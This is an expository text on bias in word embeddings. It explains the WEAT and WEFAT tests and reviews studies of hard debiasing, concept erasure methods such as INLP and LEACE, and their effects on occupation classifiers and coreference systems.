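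A positive score means the word is on average closer to A than to B. In a simplified illustration by Caliskan and Lewis, "home" has an average similarity of 0.21 to "he", "him" and "man" and of 0.76 to "she", "her" and "woman". With the male words as A, its score is −0.55.

The test statistic is the difference between the totals for the two target lists:

s(X, Y, A, B) = Σ_{x in X} s(x, A, B) − Σ_{y in Y} s(y, A, B)

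Any two lists of words will differ a little, so the WEAT includes a permutation test. The test pools the target words, divides them into two equal groups in every possible way, and computes the statistic for each division. The p-value is the share of divisions that produce a statistic at least as large as the original one. If flowers and insects did not differ in pleasantness, many divisions would meet that threshold.

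The effect size is the difference between the two average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores of all the target words:

d = [ mean_{x in X} s(x, A, B) − mean_{y in Y} s(y, A, B) ] / std_{w in X ∪ Y} s(w, A, B)

### A test with four words

Suppose that "rose" and "lily" have scores of 0.10 and 0.06, and "wasp" and "flea" have scores of −0.02 and −0.06. (These numbers are invented.) The test statistic is 0.16 − (−0.08) = 0.24. There are only six ways to divide four words into two equal groups:

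| First group | Second group | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|
| rose, lily | wasp, flea | 0.24 |
| rose, wasp | lily, flea | 0.08 |
| rose, flea | lily, wasp | 0 |
| lily, wasp | rose, flea | 0 |
| lily, flea | rose, wasp | −0.08 |
| wasp, flea | rose, lily | −0.24 |

Only the real division reaches 0.24, so the p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17. This is the lowest p-value possible with two words per list, so a test that small can never reach the usual threshold of 0.05. The formula in the paper counts only divisions that exceed the real statistic, which would give a p-value of zero here, but the text beside it reads "observed (or greater)". Two lists of eight words allow 12,870 divisions. Two lists of 25 allow more than 100 trillion, so in practice software has to sample the divisions or approximate their distribution.

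The average scores are 0.08 for the flowers and −0.04 for the insects, a difference of 0.12. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.063, so the effect size is 0.12 / 0.063 ≈ 1.90. This standard deviation uses the population formula, which divides the sum of squared deviations by four. Dividing by three, as statisticians do for a sample, would give an effect size of 1.64.

An effect size of 1.90 is close to the maximum of 2. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) mention this maximum in a footnote in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, the longer preprint of their 2017 article. The effect size is limited because its denominator, the standard deviation of all the words' scores, grows with the gap between the two lists. If both flowers had the same score and both insects had the same lower score, every word would lie half the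 gap from the overall average. The standard deviation would then be half the gap, and the ratio would be 2. Any variation within the lists makes the denominator larger and the ratio smaller.

Dividing all four scores by ten gives 0.010, 0.006, −0.002 and −0.006. The difference and the standard deviation both shrink by a factor of ten, so the effect size is still 1.90. A weak association can have the same effect size as a strong one, provided it separates the two lists equally well. Adding 0.20 to every score also leaves the effect size at 1.90, although all four words would then be closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones. A high effect size therefore doesn't mean that insects are associated with unpleasantness in the corpus. Control words could help distinguish these cases, but *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) reports that many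 studies use none.

The conventional thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 do not apply to the WEAT either. They are meant for an effect size that divides by the variation within each group. In this example that variation is only 0.02, which would give an effect size of 6. With eight words per list, randomly dividing the words produces a WEAT effect size of 0.5 or more roughly one time in six. Other researchers later proved that the WEAT has further mathematical flaws.

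### Ten tests on two embeddings

Caliskan and colleagues ran the WEAT on 300-dimensional GloVe vectors, which GloVe's developers had trained on 840 billion tokens (roughly, words) of web text. Because they used vectors that anyone could download, they had fewer choices to make themselves and tested what developers were putting into applications. They then repeated every test on the Google News embedding, which was trained with word2vec on a much smaller corpus.

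| Target words | Attribute words | Effect size in people (IAT) | GloVe, web text | word2vec, Google News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| Musical instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| European-American, African-American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| The same, with names from a hiring study | Pleasant, unpleasant | – | 1.50 | 1.24 |
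| The same, with names from a hiring study | Pleasant, unpleasant (shorter lists) | – | 1.28 | 0.72 |
| Male, female names | Career, family | 0.72 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Mathematics, arts | Male, female words | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| Science, arts | Male, female words | 1.47 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Mental, physical disease | Temporary, permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| Young, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 | −0.08 |

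In the GloVe vectors, all ten results point in the expected direction with p-values below 0.05. The effect size of 1.81 for career and family is so close to the maximum possible that the scores of the male names ("John", "Paul", "Mike") and the female names ("Amy", "Joan", "Lisa") can hardly overlap.

The GloVe results match the IAT only in the direction of the effects. The career and family test has the smallest effect size in people and the largest in the GloVe vectors. Across the eight tests with effect sizes for both, the two are almost uncorrelated (about −0.14). Caliskan and colleagues say that the numbers are not directly comparable.

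Caliskan and colleagues stress that they found every IAT association they tested. They chose IATs about general attitudes for which word lists were available, and psychologists had already found all eight associations in people. So the results are good evidence that the WEAT detects associations that people have. They are weaker evidence of how often it would report an association that people don't have, since none of the eight tests could have exposed that error.

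The results of the four tests that compare the pleasantness of first names changed most between the two embeddings, while the result of the career and family test, which also uses first names, hardly changed. Some of the African-American names in the original IAT were too rare even in the web corpus, so Caliskan and colleagues dropped them, along with an equal number of randomly chosen European-American names, which left 32 of each. In the Google News vectors, the effect size for these names fell from 1.41 to 0.58, and the association between age and pleasantness disappeared. Caliskan and colleagues attribute the changes to the smaller corpus, in which many names are infrequent and their vectors noisy. That is plausible, but this comparison can't separate it from two other explanations, that newspapers may write about people differently from the web as a whole and that the two embeddings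 come from different algorithms.

In the hiring study in the table, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 résumés in answer to 1,300 job advertisements and varied only the names. Applicants with European-American names were 50% more likely to get an interview. The same names differ in pleasantness in the GloVe vectors, which fits the idea that implicit associations influenced the employers. But the WEAT did not measure employers' associations, and the comparison assumes that interview invitations reflect pleasantness.

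### Testing the vectors against facts

The second test, the Word Embedding Factual Association Test (WEFAT), asks whether the vectors contain a fact about the world, such as the percentage of women in each occupation. Each word receives a score of its own:

s(w, A, B) = [ mean_{a in A} cos(w, a) − mean_{b in B} cos(w, b) ] / std_{x in A ∪ B} cos(w, x)

The numerator is the WEAT's word score, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the word's similarities to all the attribute words. Dividing by the standard deviation puts the words' scores on a common scale. A linear regression then tests how well these scaled scores predict the fact.

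The correlation of 0.90 between the scores of 50 occupation words and women's share of those occupations comes from this test. Official statistics list occupations such as "chemical engineer", but each vector stands for a single word, so Caliskan and colleagues shortened such titles to a broader term ("engineer") and left out those they couldn't shorten. They also scored 50 first names that both men and women have, such as "Kelly", "Jamie" and "Leslie", and found a correlation of 0.84 with the percentage of women among people with each name. They suggest that this correlation is lower because the name data came from the 1990 census. Some names, such as "Will", are also ordinary words, so Caliskan and colleagues discarded the 20% of candidate names whose vectors were least like those of other names.

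A straight line accounts for about 81% of the variation between occupations and 71% of the variation between names. Fitting the line requires the actual percentages, so a researcher with a corpus but no census data could only rank the occupations.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues also compared the occupation scores with the output of Google Translate. Turkish has a single pronoun for "he" and "she", and the program translated two Turkish sentences as "He is a doctor" and "She is a nurse". When they tried the 50 occupation words, it used "he" for the majority and "she" for about a quarter, and the scores predicted the pronoun almost perfectly. This does not prove that the embedding caused the translations, because a translation program can learn the same patterns directly from text.

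Some people took these correlations as proof that prejudices are true. Bryson replied that only some biases reflect reality, and those reflect only some aspects of historical reality. For example, people associate the right hand with good and the left with bad much more easily than the reverse, though for centuries hardly anyone has believed that the left side of the body is bad.

### Words as subjects

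When psychologists test 32 people, the p-value accounts for differences among people, since another 32 might respond differently. Caliskan and colleagues warn that the "subjects" in their experiments are words, so their p-values account for differences among flower names and among insect names within one fixed set of vectors. A historian therefore can't use the p-value of 10⁻⁷ for flowers and insects to judge whether another sample of texts, or another run of the training program, would give a similar result.

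They compare a WEAT result to an average over everyone who contributed to the corpus, with no way to observe how the writers differ. The people who write web pages are not a representative sample of any population, and a single embedding gives one score for all of them, which can hide disagreement between groups. According to Caliskan and Lewis, White Americans show a preference for White people on the IAT, while Black Americans show no such preference or even the opposite one.

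Even so, Caliskan and colleagues saw several uses for the tests in research on people. A psychologist who suspects an implicit association could look for it in a suitable corpus before recruiting participants. Researchers could also quickly compare the biases of different demographic groups, given large corpora written by members of each. Caliskan and colleagues also considered studying historic populations, but the method would first need to be tested and replicated.

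In the first IAT study, Korean Americans and Japanese Americans each associated their own group's names more easily with pleasant words. Bryson explains that the three researchers could not look for the same pattern with the WEAT because they could not tell which parts of the web each group had written. Historians often know who wrote their sources, but they have much less text. If some first names are too rare for a reliable result in 100 billion words of news, the problem is likely to be worse in a corpus of a few million words.

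Caliskan and colleagues' most ambitious proposal is that before anyone offers an explicit or institutional explanation for a prejudiced decision, they must show that it didn't simply result from statistical regularities absorbed with language. In *Language is biased. What should engineers do?*, a response to the preprint, Schmidt (2016) saw no reason to make this the default explanation, since bias in language could be an effect of prejudice as well as a cause. Caliskan and Lewis later accepted that social biases almost certainly shape language, but added that this doesn't rule out language shaping social biases too. Bryson also makes a more modest argument, that the results show children could learn prejudice from language, and that this makes it more likely that they do.

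### Awareness or blindness

Bolukbasi and colleagues released their debiasing method a few weeks before the preprint appeared. In *Should we let someone use AI to delete human bias?*, Bryson (2016) wrote that her team wanted to give people measurements they could use to change their culture deliberately, whereas software with debiased vectors might change how people talk without their noticing. Bryson asked who would choose the new norms, and whether technology companies should.

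Caliskan-Islam and colleagues wrote that they viewed debiasing "with skepticism". They divided an AI system's work into perception and action, and objected that debiasing alters what the system perceives instead of what it does. They called this "fairness through blindness" and preferred awareness. They said blindness is sometimes appropriate, but prejudice can return through proxies, which are features correlated with the one removed. They acknowledged that Bolukbasi and colleagues do consider this indirect bias. They also expected any correction of the vectors to damage meaning and accuracy, and to be hard to update as ideas of fairness change.

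Caliskan and colleagues gave three reasons why correcting bias is harder than it looks. First, embeddings absorb the whole range of human biases, so removing one that has been named, such as gender stereotypes, leaves the others. Second, people disagree about which associations are prejudices. The preprint's example is the stigma attached to mental illness compared with physical illness, which the researchers had also found in the vectors. They asked whether it is a prejudice and who decides whether to correct it. Third, some tasks need the association. A program that evaluates job applicants should not use occupational stereotypes, but one that analyses historical job advertisements to infer whether more men or women did the work would need them.

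The last reason, a case of the upstream use, is the strongest. The claim that debiasing necessarily harms accuracy is weaker. Hard debiasing barely changed the Google News embedding's scores on three standard benchmarks, so the general loss is small. But those benchmarks don't test gender associations, and a corrected embedding would be much less useful for studying job advertisements.

The preprint's boldest argument was that bias is identical to meaning, so removing one removes the other. Narayanan repeated it in *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. In the comments, the computer scientist Hal Daumé III objected that "doctor" may be correlated with "male" without maleness being part of what the word means, and he suspected that the definition was circular. Bryson answered that a word's meaning is the set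 of expectations people have about its use, but conceded that saying all bias is meaning may go too far.

The published article is milder than the preprint. It calls the work of Bolukbasi and colleagues complementary and omits the scepticism and the phrase about blindness. After it was published, Bryson added a note to a blog post with the same title as the preprint, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Bryson, 2016). The note said that the article was much more accurate and that the three researchers were probably "slightly mortified" by parts of the preprint. Bryson did not specify which parts, so the passages on debiasing are best read as an early position.

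Both versions recommend controlling what a system does. The article suggests mathematical definitions of non-discrimination for decisions, or systems that combine statistical learning with explicit rules of conduct. In *FAQ for our semantics paper*, Bryson (2017) gives the example of a program that drafts the sentence "the typical programmer likes to tie his tie in a knot" and a rule, which people can inspect, that changes "his" to "their". Such a rule works for a visible pronoun but is harder to write for a search engine that ranks John's page above Mary's, because no single word in the output is wrong. The preprint also proposed using the tests to choose less prejudiced training texts, which would make the WEAT a tool for the downstream use without altering any vectors.

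Schmidt thought that the preprint left engineers with too little to do. Engineers can see without a professional ethicist that a job-recommendation program needs debiasing, and telling them to consult one before they change an embedding would in practice mean telling them to do nothing. Schmidt also thought the two teams could be reconciled if developers distributed uncorrected embeddings and debiased them only when using them. That would preserve the original vectors for researchers, but Schmidt suspected that in most cases no one would get around to the debiasing.

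## Does debiasing remove the bias from the embedding?

After hard debiasing, "nurse" is exactly as similar to "she" as to "he". But it can still be close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which writers also associate with women. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, measured how much gender remains in such similarities between supposedly neutral words. They examined the corrected Google News embedding and GN-GloVe, whose developers had changed GloVe's training to concentrate gender information in the last entry of each vector, which users can then remove. They concluded that both methods mostly hide the bias instead of removing it.

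### Finding gender in the corrected vectors

Gonen and Goldberg scored each word's bias by its position along the he − she direction in the uncorrected vectors. They left out words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother" and "queen", then tested whether the corrected vectors still reflected these scores.

The clustering test used the 500 most male-leaning and the 500 most female-leaning words. A standard algorithm, k-means, sorted these 1,000 words into two groups using only the distances between their vectors. The test then measured how well the groups matched the words' original lean.

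In another test, Gonen and Goldberg counted how many of a word's 100 nearest neighbours originally leaned male, and correlated that share with the word's own original bias. They did this for the whole vocabulary and again for the list of professions.

They also trained a nonlinear support vector machine on 1,000 of the 5,000 most gendered words and used it to predict the original gender lean of the other 4,000.

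| Test | Google News, original | Google News, hard debiasing | GloVe, original | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match original lean | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Correlation with neighbours' bias, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Correlation with neighbours' bias, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Classifier accuracy on unseen words | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

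Guessing would give about 50% in the clustering and classifier tests, so the corrected vectors are much closer to the originals than to chance.

Finally, Gonen and Goldberg repeated three WEATs, using first names because hard debiasing deals directly with words such as "she" and "brother". In the hard-debiased vectors, male names were still more associated with careers, mathematics and science, and female names with family and the arts. The p-values were 0 for career and family, 0.00016 for mathematics and arts, and 0.0467 for science and arts, which is just below the usual threshold. But p-values don't measure how much an association has weakened. *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (Dev and Phillips, 2019) reported effect sizes for career and family, using GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia. Hard debiasing lowered the effect size from 1.62 to 1.22, where the maximum is 2.

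It is less clear how much of what remains should be called bias. The most female-leaning words in the clustering test include "bra", "mums" and "breastfeeding", and the most male-leaning include "rookie", "journeyman" and "training camp". Any useful embedding will put "rookie" near "training camp", because both are about sport. An embedding that scored 50% on this test would probably have lost a good deal of ordinary meaning. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) make a similar point about neighbours in *Null It Out*, noting that "chemist" may count as male-leaning only because it is close to other scientific professions that used to lean male.

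Gonen and Goldberg's worry doesn't depend on the name, though. They imagine a résumé-screening program trained on biased hiring records. It can discriminate by gender without the word "he" if the other words on a résumé still fall into a male and a female group.

### Why so little changes

Most words have only a small component along the gender direction, so removing it barely changes their similarities. For two neutral words of length 1 with gender components a and b, the new cosine similarity is

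cos′ = (cos − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If two occupation words lean the same way by the average amount, 0.08, and have a cosine of 0.50, debiasing changes it to 0.497.

Strongly gendered words move more, but not enough to mix the two groups. Suppose two female-leaning words each have a component of 0.3 along the gender direction and a cosine of 0.50 with each other. Debiasing lowers that cosine to 0.45. If one of them has a cosine of 0.10 with a male-leaning word whose component is −0.3, debiasing raises that cosine to 0.21, so the word is still much closer to the other female-leaning word.

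Bolukbasi and colleagues had called such leftover similarity indirect bias. Gonen and Goldberg showed how widespread it is.

### A proof that projection works

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, proved what sounds like the opposite: under certain conditions, subtracting the gender component from a word's vector is equivalent to training the embedding on an unbiased corpus.

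Their definition of "unbiased" is narrow. In the table M of co-occurrence statistics that skip-gram and GloVe implicitly factorise, the entry for word w and context x is the dot product of a word vector and a context vector, w · x_c. Take a set S of word pairs, such as she–he and woman–man. A word w is unbiased with respect to S if, for every pair (x, y) in S,

M(w, x) = M(w, y)

For skip-gram, this means that "nurse" has the same PMI with "she" as with "he", and the same PMI with "woman" as with "man".

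The proof is short. The two entries are equal exactly when w · (x_c − y_c) = 0. If the embedding reproduces the table without error, and the context vectors have the same geometry as the word vectors, then each context vector is the same constant λ times the corresponding word vector. So

w · (x_c − y_c) = λ w · (x − y)

Subtracting from w its projection onto the span of all the differences x − y leaves a vector perpendicular to every difference. The right-hand side is then zero for every pair, so the two entries are equal.

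Hard debiasing as Bolukbasi and colleagues ran it doesn't meet these conditions. They rescaled all vectors to length 1, which destroys information needed to reproduce the table. They removed only the leading principal component of ten pairs, while the theorem requires removing the full span, which can have up to ten dimensions. An embedding with only 300 dimensions also can't reproduce its table exactly. The theorem therefore gives a reason to think projection is sensible and helps show how to do it better, but it doesn't provide a guarantee for the embedding Gonen and Goldberg tested.

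Even if every condition held, the two results would be compatible. The theorem makes the entries for "nurse" with "she" and "he" equal, but it doesn't require the entry for "nurse" with "receptionist" to match any other, and Gonen and Goldberg's tests rely on similarities like that one. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that the guarantee doesn't even cover another gendered pair, such as policewoman–policeman, if the difference between its two vectors points in another direction. They suggest that this may explain why words still cluster by gender.

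Dev and Phillips came close to creating the theorem's unbiased corpus. In 4.57 billion tokens of Wikipedia text, they swapped each occurrence of a word from a list of 75 gendered pairs for its partner with probability one half. For example, "he was a doctor" became "she was a doctor" about half the time. They then trained GloVe on the altered text.

To check the result, they ranked professions by similarity to a set of male words, then by similarity to the matching female words. The correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.80 to 0.98, so the pairs had become almost interchangeable. But when they used male and female first names, which they had not swapped, the correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.71. The WEAT effect size for career and family was still 1.16. The association may have weakened more than this relative measure suggests, but it clearly remained. Balancing the pronouns in a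 corpus leaves many other gender cues in the text.

### Choosing the words to neutralise

The projection can also fail simply because someone applies it to the wrong words. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that Bolukbasi and colleagues' extended list of words exempt from debiasing includes "wolf cub" and "Au Lait" but not "godfather".

They replaced the list with a rule that uses two directions. One comes from pairs that define gender, such as man–woman, and the other from stereotyped pairs, such as doctor–midwife. The rule neutralises a word only if its component along the stereotype direction is larger than the one along the defining direction. They compared the two approaches by counting how many strongly gendered analogies remained in skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia.

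| How the words were chosen | Appropriate analogies preserved (king–queen) | Biased analogies preserved (doctor–nurse) |
|---|---|---|
| Extended list of Bolukbasi and colleagues | 16.5% | 80.0% |
| Rule of Ethayarajh and colleagues | 94.9% | 36.7% |

The old list had almost the opposite effect from what its makers intended. Both rows use the same projection, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of words. The comparison may slightly favor the new rule, because biased analogies help define its second direction and are also used to test it. Even so, more than a third of the biased analogies remained.

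Dev and Phillips projected every word, including "king" and "queen", instead of using a list to exempt some. This lowered the WEAT effect size to 1.23, about as much as hard debiasing did, and did less damage to the embedding. On one benchmark of word similarity, the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.637 to 0.627 after simple projection and to 0.537 after hard debiasing. Bolukbasi and colleagues had found hardly any loss from hard debiasing on the Google News vectors. The larger loss may be partly due to Dev and Phillips's version of the method, because the equalize formula they printed differs from the original and, taken literally, would give both words of a pair the same vector. Projecting every word can also erase the difference between "king" and "queen" that the list was meant to protect.

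### Removing every linear trace

If one direction is not enough, the obvious next step is to remove more of them. Ravfogel and colleagues let a classifier find them. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier, which separates the groups with a flat boundary, to predict gender from the vectors.
2. Remove from every vector the component that this classifier uses.
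3. Train a new classifier on the altered vectors, and repeat until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the commonest group.

Vectors that reach this point are called "linearly guarded". This kind of work came to be called concept erasure, which means changing vectors so that a given class of classifier can no longer recover a property from them.

Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of INLP on GloVe vectors, using 7,500 male-leaning, 7,500 female-leaning and 7,500 neutral words. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-leaning from female-leaning words fell from 100% to 49.3%. The two groups no longer formed separate clusters, and the three WEATs with names were no longer significant. Accuracy was 54.4% after ten rounds, which remove ten learned directions, compared with 80.7% after removing ten directions chosen by hand, the differences of pairs such as she–he.

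However, the vectors still contained information about gender. A small neural network recovered it with 85.0% accuracy, and the correlation between a profession's original bias and that of its neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. Oddly, the type of classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used, one with a curved boundary, did no better than chance on these vectors, so testing with it alone would have wrongly suggested that the information was gone.

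INLP also removes more than it needs to. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) achieved comparable linear guarding with a single projection along the difference between the two groups' average vectors. This disturbed the words' nearest neighbours less. They noticed that most of INLP's effects appear after it has achieved linear guarding. INLP gave better WEAT scores, but they doubted that its extra rounds were removing subtler forms of bias.

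Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) explained in *LEACE* why one projection can suffice. They proved that a set of vectors is linearly guarded if and only if every group has the same average vector. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of a vector's entries, so its average output for a group depends only on the group's average vector. If every group has the same average vector, the classifier's average output is also the same for every group, and it can't beat a constant guess under any convex loss. Convex losses include the usual penalties for training linear classifiers.

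Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the vectors:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − x̄)

Here x̄ is the overall average. The matrix W rescales the data so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the part that correlates with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a concept with two values, such as male and female, this removes a single direction.

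This guarantee does not cover nonlinear classifiers. Suppose two female-leaning words are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and two male-leaning words are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE would change nothing, and logistic regression would give both coordinates zero weight. Yet multiplying the coordinates separates the groups perfectly, giving 1 for the female-leaning words and −1 for the male-leaning ones. Even a straight line can classify three of the four words correctly, because the guarantee concerns the loss that training minimises, not the number of correct answers. It also holds exactly only for the data used to fit the eraser.

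### Erasure against nonlinear classifiers

Most work since then has moved from single words to the vectors that language models compute for whole texts. In a common test, the debiasing method has to remove a person's gender from the vector for their short biography while keeping their profession.

In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) measured how much information about gender and two other concepts remained in 13 language models after linear erasure. A small neural network still predicted the concept better than guessing the most common answer, by about 18 percentage points after LEACE and about 14 after INLP.

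One way to close this gap is to map the vectors into a larger space with a nonlinear function, called a kernel, and erase the concept linearly there. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that this protects only against classifiers that are linear in that particular space. Other researchers train an eraser against an opposing network that tries to recover the concept, but a different network can often still recover it. Kenna (2021) did find in *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings* that such training lowered the accuracy of Gonen and Goldberg's clustering test to 66%, but the embedding contained only 1,312 words from a single novella.

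In July 2025, Saillenfest and Lemberger still called the general problem largely open in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*. Measured results have improved a good deal since. Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, reduces the statistical dependence between the vectors and the concept in small steps. MANCE repeatedly trains a network to find the concept and shifts each vector to weaken the prediction, but only in directions in which similar, unaltered vectors vary. When Avitan and colleagues allowed a loss of up to five points in profession accuracy, their best version reduced gender prediction to chance in 12 of the 13 models. With a limit of one point, it did so in only three.

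*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) trains one network to compress each vector into a version without gender, and another to rebuild the original from that version plus the gender label. With vectors from BERT, accuracy in predicting gender fell to about 56%, roughly chance for these data, while accuracy in predicting profession stayed at about 74%. With Obliviator, profession accuracy was at most 61% at the same level of erasure.

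They also prove that the erased vectors contain no trace of gender if the rebuilding is perfect and the vectors are statistically independent of gender. Real training doesn't meet these conditions. The proof also assumes that everything worth keeping is already independent of gender, which isn't true of professions. MANCE has no guarantee, and its near-chance results hold for the kind of network that Avitan and colleagues used as a test. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can stop every nonlinear classifier without damaging the vectors, unless someone knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the vectors could contain the concept in encrypted form.

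Even linear erasure involves a choice that better algorithms can't avoid. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that when a concept is associated with the task, no one can guard it linearly both overall and within each task group without losing the linear signal for the task. Averages show why. Suppose that a set of biographies contains only nurses and surgeons, and that 90% of the women but only 20% of the men are nurses. If female and male nurses have the same average vector n, and female and male surgeons the same average vector s, then the average for all women differs from the average for all men by

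(0.9 − 0.2)(n − s)

This is zero only if n = s, and then a linear classifier can't tell nurses from surgeons. So an engineer who wants to keep the professions apart can't remove both the overall difference between women and men and the differences within each profession. Making the averages for all women and all men equal leaves a difference between female and male nurses, or between female and male surgeons. Removing the differences within each profession lets anyone who can recognise a nurse guess that the nurse is probably a woman.

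## Do applications become fairer when their embeddings are debiased?

Most people who correct an embedding care more about the program that will use it than about the vectors themselves, and they assume that less biased vectors will make the program treat people more fairly. Bolukbasi and colleagues did not test this assumption on any application. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) found no research confirming it, although more than a third of the papers in a recent survey of bias in language technology dealt with embeddings.

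Testing whether debiased embeddings make an application fairer takes two kinds of measurement. An intrinsic metric, such as the WEAT or direct bias, measures bias in the vectors. An extrinsic metric measures unequal behaviour in an application, usually as a difference in error rates. Suppose a program looks for abusive tweets in a collection where 100 abusive tweets target women and 100 target men. It flags 80 tweets about women, of which 60 are abusive, and 80 about men, of which 72 are abusive. Its precision, the share of flagged tweets that are abusive, is 75% for women and 90% for men. Its recall, the share of abusive tweets that it flags, is 60% for women and 72% for men. The gap is 15 percentage points in precision and 12 in recall.

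According to *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022), few studies use both kinds of metric, and an intrinsic bias is "only theoretically harmful" without evidence from a concrete task.

Correcting the vectors may not be enough to make an application fairer. Gender can still be recovered from them after hard debiasing, and the application also learns from its own training examples. A program that learns to recognise nurses from thousands of biographies, most of them about women, can learn to associate nurses with women from those biographies even if the vectors don't contain that association.

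### Guessing occupations from biographies

Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, tested hard debiasing on almost 400,000 short biographies from the web. Bolukbasi was also the first author of the original hard debiasing paper. The three researchers trained a neural network to predict which of 28 occupations each person had. The words in the biographies were represented by 100-dimensional GloVe vectors, which stayed fixed, so training could not undo the debiasing.

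For each occupation, they compared how often the network correctly identified the occupation of the women and the men who held it. If it identified 80% of male surgeons but only 70% of female surgeons, the gap for surgeons would be 10 points. They then averaged the gaps over all 28 occupations. They also trained a simple classifier to predict each person's gender from the network's internal summary of the biography, to test how much information about gender remained there.

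| What the network received | Accuracy on occupations | Average gap between women and men | Accuracy in predicting gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 81.8% | 9.1 points | 86% |
| Original vectors, gendered words deleted from the text | 80.4% | 7.0 points | 68% |
| Hard-debiased vectors | 80.7% | 11.9 points | 88% |
| "Strongly debiased" vectors | 81.7% | 6.9 points | 66% |

Hard debiasing made the gap almost a third larger. Prost and colleagues think this happened because the method leaves words such as "she" and "her" alone. About 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, and in the original vectors their small gender components add noise that partly masks the pronouns. Men's and women's biographies overlapped heavily when Prost and colleagues averaged the gender components of all the words in each biography, but separated clearly when they averaged only those of the gender-specific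 words. Hard debiasing removes the neutral words' gender components, so the network receives a clearer signal of each person's gender.

This explanation fits the averages, but the classifier's accuracy in predicting gender rose by only two points, which seems small for so much extra unfairness. Prost and colleagues give one figure per condition, with no range from repeated training runs, so part of the increase could be chance.

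Their remedy, strong debiasing, neutralises every word in the vocabulary, including "he" and "she". The equalize step removes the other differences within each pair, so both words end up with the same vector. Strong debiasing reduced the gap by about a quarter with almost no loss of accuracy. Both steps mattered. Projecting every word without equalizing, much like Dev and Phillips's simple projection, increased the gap to 10.3 points, while equalizing alone reduced it to 8.0.

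The remaining 66% accuracy in predicting gender is close to the lowest possible for a network that recognises occupations. Always guessing the more common gender overall would be right about 54% of the time. But because some occupations are dominated by one gender, guessing the more common gender in each person's occupation would be right about 63% of the time, going by the counts that Prost and colleagues give. Even with gender hidden this well, three quarters of the original gap between women and men remained.

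### Deciding who "she" is

Strong debiasing suits a program that has no need to distinguish "he" from "she", but a coreference system needs that distinction to work out which words in a text refer to the same person. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced WinoBias, a test for such systems. Its 3,160 sentences refer to people by occupation, using 40 occupations in all, as in "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." Here the pronoun refers to the physician, whether it is "he" or "she". Each sentence appears with both pronouns, and a fair system should do equally well on both versions.

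Zhao and colleagues called a sentence pro-stereotypical if its pronoun matches the gender that dominates the occupation in US labour statistics, and anti-stereotypical if it doesn't. They scored systems by F1, which combines precision and recall. Three systems of very different designs scored on average 21.1 points higher on pro-stereotypical sentences.

One of the three was a neural network that used GloVe vectors. Its training texts, a collection called OntoNotes, were a second source of bias. More than 80% of the people referred to by a gendered pronoun in OntoNotes are male, and mentions of men are more than twice as likely as mentions of women to include a job title. Zhao and colleagues therefore tried replacing people's names with codes such as "E1", substituting hard-debiased vectors for the originals, and adding a copy of the training texts with the genders swapped. The table gives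 the gap between the two kinds of sentence. In the easier sentences, grammar alone determines whom the pronoun refers to.

| Changes to the neural system | Gap, harder sentences | Gap, easier sentences | F1 on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 13.5 | 67.7 |
| Names replaced | 21.3 | 16.1 | 66.4 |
| Names replaced, hard-debiased vectors | 7.9 | 0.9 | 66.5 |
| Names replaced, gender-swapped copy added | 5.9 | 2.8 | 66.2 |
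| All three | 1.1 | 2.1 | 66.3 |

Hard debiasing removed nearly two thirds of the gap on the harder sentences when the names had already been replaced. This is the best evidence that it can make an application fairer. Zhao and colleagues didn't test the debiased vectors with the original names, so we can't tell from the table how much the vectors alone would reduce the gap. The gender-swapped copy reduced the gap slightly more without any change to the vectors, and only combining the two brought the gap on the harder sentences close to zero.

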